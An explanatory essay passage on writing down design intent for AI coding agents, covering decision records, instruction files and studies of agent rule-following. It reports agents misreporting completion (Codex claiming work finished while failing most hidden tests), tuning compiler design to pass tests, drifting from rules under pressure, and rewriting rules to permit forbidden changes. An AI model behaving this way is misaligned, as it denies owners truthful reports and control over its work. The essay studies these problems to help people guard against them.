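Python's enhancement proposals record features the project rejected as well as those it accepted. A 2007 proposal, PEP 3136, would have let a programmer exit several nested loops with one command. Nobody doubted that it could work, but Guido van Rossum, who then had the final say over the language, rejected it, partly because he expected people to misuse it more often than they used it well. The proposal is still on Python's website with his reasons, so anyone who has the same idea can read them before writing code.

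Some teams keep architecture decision records for smaller choices. Each is a short file stored with the code. The reporting site might have had this one:

```
Decision 12: Store only the date of a report
Status:      Accepted
Reason:      With an exact time, someone could match a report
             to other records and identify the sender.
Consequence: Managers cannot sort reports within a day.
```

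An agent asked to add times could find this file, and a reviewer could cite it when refusing the change. If the company changes its mind, it writes a new record and marks the old one as superseded, so the earlier reasoning stays available.

A project can also list its non-goals, the things it has decided not to do. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers, includes a section for them in its design proposal template. Such a list is especially useful with agents, because an agent told to improve the software may otherwise mistake a missing feature for an oversight and add it.

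Most projects write down far less than this. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites earlier studies that found decision records are rare in open source, and architecture documents are usually informal, seldom updated and often written by one person. Much of a project's intent is therefore known only to its maintainers, who enforce it by rejecting working code that conflicts with it. DataFusion's maintainers did this when they stopped accepting special-case patches for subqueries.

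### Whether instruction files improve results

For agents, the closest equivalent to these records is an instruction file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md (a format several agents share). The file may list the project's folders, give the build and test commands, and set rules such as "Do not import moment" (moment is a JavaScript library for dates).

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help agents complete tasks. They ran four agents, with and without the files, on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files. The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4%, which could easily be chance. Files the agents wrote themselves lowered it by about 2%, which could also be chance. Cost rose by up to 19% with the developers' files and by an average of 23% with the agents'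 own.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models. Claude Code succeeded in 24 of 45 runs without an instruction file and 25 of 45 with one. Codex succeeded in 30 of 51 runs without a file and 29 of 51 with one. When agents narrowly failed, they had usually made a programming mistake that nothing in the file would have prevented. The study used only 17 tasks, too few to detect a modest benefit reliably.

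The files did change how the agents worked. In Gloaguen's experiment, agents used the Python package tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise. In Khatri's study, one project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that warning, Claude ran the whole suite an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7, and finished in about a quarter less time.

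These experiments scored the agents by whether their code passed tests, but the main reason for writing down an intent constraint is that tests do not check it. If an agent obeys a rule against storing exact times, its test score won't improve. The results are good evidence against long descriptions of the codebase, since agents can learn the same things by reading the code, but they provide little evidence about whether a short list of prohibitions is useful. Gloaguen and colleagues likewise recommend limiting the files to requirements that an agent would not find elsewhere.

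A rule can also do harm if it conflicts with the task. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four agents a one-page file of rules. One rule told them to add idempotency keys, identifiers that let a server recognise a repeated request and avoid, for example, charging a customer twice. Another told them to do exactly what the task asked, and the tasks did not ask for these keys. Three agents followed the task, and their scores on hidden tests moved by less than 2.5 points. Codex required the keys anyway, and its score fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. In 11 of its 36 steps, it reported that the work was complete despite failing more than half of the hidden tests. Dhuri had not planned the clash, and Codex's reading of the rules was not absurd. Owners who write several rules should say which takes priority.

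### Whether agents keep to the rules

In *ANCHOR*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2026) measured agents' obedience directly by adding realistic constraints to 358 programming tasks, such as changing files only in a certain folder, reproducing a bug before repairing it, or reporting which tests the agent had run. The best of 19 combinations of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.8 in Cline, satisfied 70.1% of the individual constraints but met every scored requirement in only 19.0% of the tasks.

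The second figure is low because each task had about eight constraints. If an agent had a 70% chance of keeping each one, independently of the others, it would keep all eight only about 6% of the time. The actual figure is higher, which suggests that failures clustered on some tasks. Many failures concerned the order of the work, the use of tools or the final report, so they did not necessarily cause problems in the code. Still, an owner who lists eight rules can expect an agent to break at least one most of the time.

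Telling agents the relevant rules helps, but they still break some of them. When Yu and colleagues showed agents the design rules for each issue and asked them to revise their patches, the share of Claude Sonnet 4.5's patches that broke a rule fell from 37% to 31%. In one case an agent recognised that it should reuse existing code, but kept its own version as well. Newer models may do better.

Agents seem to follow instructions less reliably in long sessions. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) varied the length of the configuration file, a rule's position in it, the number of files and whether another instruction contradicted the rule. Ghimire and Damian report that file structure did not affect how well agents complied, but compliance fell as the session went on. The study was not designed to test this decline, which emerged during the analysis. *Asymmetric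 Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that pressure had a more consistent effect than the number of steps. Agents increasingly broke their instructions when they met arguments that appealed to a value such as security or privacy.

Cursor tried to prevent drift during its browser project by reminding agents of the goal in their prompts and having them rewrite their notes often instead of only adding to them. Lin doesn't report how much either measure helped. Giving each worker one small task probably helps, because the session ends before the worker has much time to drift.

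Even an agent that follows its instructions can gradually spoil a program's design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to keep extending their own programs as new requirements arrived. It specified what each program should do but left the internal structure to the agents. By the study's measures, the agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose and 2.0 times as structurally eroded as the code in 473 open-source Python projects. The best agent passed only 14.8% of the checkpoints, so the programs often failed to work correctly as well.

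### Rules that the code already breaks

An agent may also find that the code contradicts its instructions. Ghimire and Damian checked instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects against the code. Only about 2.2% of the files and folders listed were missing or misnamed. They also found 184 rules about which parts of the code may use which other parts or libraries. The code already broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day they were written.

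In one project, the instruction file told agents not to use a certain library in business code, but that code already imported it 107 times. A new programmer would probably ask a colleague, but an agent has to choose between the instruction and the 107 examples, and the experiments on insecure code showed that agents readily copy the code around them. In most cases, the code that broke the rule was older than the project's first instruction file. The owners seem to have described the design they wanted without saying that the code did not fully follow it yet, often during a slow move away from an old library.

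Few commits broke the rules once they were in place. Ghimire and Damian confirmed new violations in 5 of 1,728 commits with signs of agent help (0.29%) and 9 of 5,752 other commits (0.16%). The difference could be due to chance. There is no sign in these projects that agents are breaking written rules on a large scale, but most of the rules forbade an import, which is about the simplest kind of rule to follow.

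One suggestion is to record the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change. For example, an agent that reads "We are removing this library. 107 uses remain. Do not add another" can see why existing code breaks the rule. CI can then accept the 107 existing uses and reject any new ones.

### Turning rules into checks

Cursor's browser agents kept adding outside libraries, some as temporary scaffolding, until particular ones were banned by name in a later run. Lin also found that prohibitions such as "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish. He gives no counts for either finding.

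A ban on specific libraries is easy to check, because a program only has to compare the project's dependencies with the banned list. But an agent can choose a similar library that is not on the list. A project that wants very few dependencies could list the permitted ones instead and have CI reject everything else.

*ContextCov* (2026) describes a system that turns the rules in an instruction file into checks. For Microsoft's code editor VS Code, it maps the dependencies between files and reports code that crosses the boundaries between the editor's layers. The map cannot show violations of some rules, such as one that forbids a component from reaching directly into another's stored data. For these rules, which need more judgement, the system asks an AI model and warns of possible violations.

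On the misconduct site, a check that forbids the dashboard from importing the server log would have blocked the fourth change. But an agent could break the promise another way, by copying the log into a database that the dashboard already reads, so somebody still has to consider whether changes keep the promise.

Checks also need maintenance. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is by a developer who recorded 118 failures by coding agents, most of them within six weeks. It describes a false alarm that came back weeks later and failures caused by the fixes. A check that often blocks legitimate work gives people a reason to turn it off.

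Cursor's later system also links the agents' shared design documents to the code. In Lin's account of the SQLite runs, code that depends on a decision contains a reference to its document, and the compiler checks these references. After an agent reconciles two contradictory documents, the references carry the result to the code that relied on them. Ordinary documents lack these links, so a programmer can change a decision and miss some of the code it affects. The compiler can confirm that a reference is valid, but not that the code does what the document describes.

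### Decisions that later agents can use

Muku tested whether a recorded decision would stop an agent from repeating an earlier mistake. The test project had two login modules that offered the same function. The team had approved only one, and nothing in the code indicated which. One session recorded the team's decision, and a new session then had to say which module to import.

Without the record, the agents chose the wrong module in all five runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and all five with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but they chose the right one every time they had it. A better model could not have solved this by reasoning, because the repository did not contain the answer.

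The agents without the record called the choice "a genuine tie", but random guessing would produce ten wrong answers in a row only about once in a thousand times. The agents probably shared a preference for the unapproved module. If the team had approved that module instead, they might have scored perfectly without any record. The experiment also used one direct question, with one relevant decision available. In a large project, an agent has to realise that a relevant decision might exist and find it among hundreds of others.

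Cursor's agents own a folder called the Field Guide, and the harness gives its index to every agent at the start. The agents choose what goes in the folder, subject only to a limit on the number of lines. Lin thinks they should record surprises so that the next agent doesn't run into the same ones. He calls the early results promising but gives no figures.

Instruction files tend to grow because people add rules and rarely delete any. The line limit addresses this, but it also forces agents to decide what to drop. A rule that has prevented a mistake for months may look unnecessary because nobody has made the mistake lately. A short reason beside each rule would help, but in a census of popular GitHub projects cited by Ghimire and Damian, 74% of instructions to agents included none.

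### An expert's view of the C compiler

Carlini's compiler shows what agents build when their goal leaves the design open. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, examined its code and history in *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026). He found a conventional structure, largely in place from the first major commit, and good design documents for the main parts. He compared the compiler to what a strong undergraduate team might produce early in a project, and called that remarkable.

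He criticized several design choices that seemed meant to pass the tests, where a human engineer would have built something more general. He thought one flaw would keep the compiler from working well on programs outside its test suite, and the project's list of bugs appeared to confirm this. This is one expert's reading, but it is more informative about the design than another test score would be.

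Lattner also saw nothing new in the compiler, which followed decades of published practice. That suited a C compiler, where the usual design is a good one, but it is a risk when owners want something unusual. Most websites store exact times and put user names in their logs, so an agent that fills gaps in its instructions with common practice would readily make the first two changes to the misconduct site.

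### Whether a good specification is enough

Lin argues that as agents take over programming, engineers will mainly write specifications, and that the scarce resource will be "the right description of intent". His best evidence is the SQLite runs, in which agents built a database from its manual.

But that manual describes a finished program. SQLite's developers wrote it over many years, as users ran into problems and the developers decided how the software should behave. Few owners have a manual like that when they start a new project.

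Lin writes that in Cursor's own browser project, by contrast, his team was learning how to build a browser while the agents built it, and kept changing the instructions. An early request to implement the web's specifications led agents to work on features that hardly anyone uses. The team also assumed that the browser would be reasonably fast, but agents balanced speed with their other goals only after the team gave explicit instructions and enforced time limits.

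In hindsight, all of these were faults in the specification, as Lin says of the browser's unsuitable first design. But the team found them by looking at what the agents had built, so telling it to write a better specification at the start would not have helped much. Similarly, the weakness of the Django fix became clear only after the project had merged it.

Agents do make learning this way take less effort. In the later browser run, they reorganised the whole project into many separate packages. The code was badly broken at first but worked again within a few days. An owner who can accept that disruption may do well to write a short specification, study the result and start again. Starting again is much harder once people depend on the software or it holds their data, and some mistakes never show up in a prototype. Employees might use the misconduct site for months before one discovered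 that a manager knew who had written a report.

More detail is not always better either. Lin warns that a model given a list of specific tasks will concentrate on those and neglect whatever the list leaves out. He also points out that a group of agents may alter a program's meaning at any step, unlike a compiler, which always preserves it. Owners therefore need to compare the result with what they want now, which may differ from what they originally wrote.

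### Who may change the rules

An agent that can edit both the code and the rules can make a forbidden change acceptable by rewriting the rule. It may do this unintentionally, by assuming that the instructions are out of date when they disagree with the code. People do this too. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which fewer than half of the detected violations of the intended design were gone after four months, and architects often changed the description of the design instead of the code.

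Requiring an owner to approve every edit to an instruction file, as a defence against poisoned files, would prevent this too, but it would slow down harmless corrections. When a commit moves a folder, the same commit should correct the file that lists its location. Ghimire and Damian found that developers or their agents had fixed 61% of such outdated entries, mostly in the commit that caused them, and that entries not fixed at once tended to stay wrong.

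A project can get both benefits by keeping descriptions and rules in separate files. Agents could update the list of folders and commands as they work, with ordinary review. The code-owner file would send any change to the rules or decision records to the people responsible for them. A rule change should probably also have its own pull request, so that a reviewer can consider it before seeing the finished feature that depends on it.

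Notes like those in the Field Guide belong somewhere between the two. Agents should be free to warn their successors about a slow test or a misleading function name, but they should never be able to use a note to lift a ban. If an agent thinks a rule is wrong, it can propose a change and explain what the rule is preventing.

The owners have to answer these proposals, or the rules will go out of date and agents will have good reason to doubt them. Sometimes the programmers who own the code are not the right people to decide. On the misconduct site, they could approve a change to Decision 12, but the company had promised anonymity, and employees had already sent reports because they trusted that promise.
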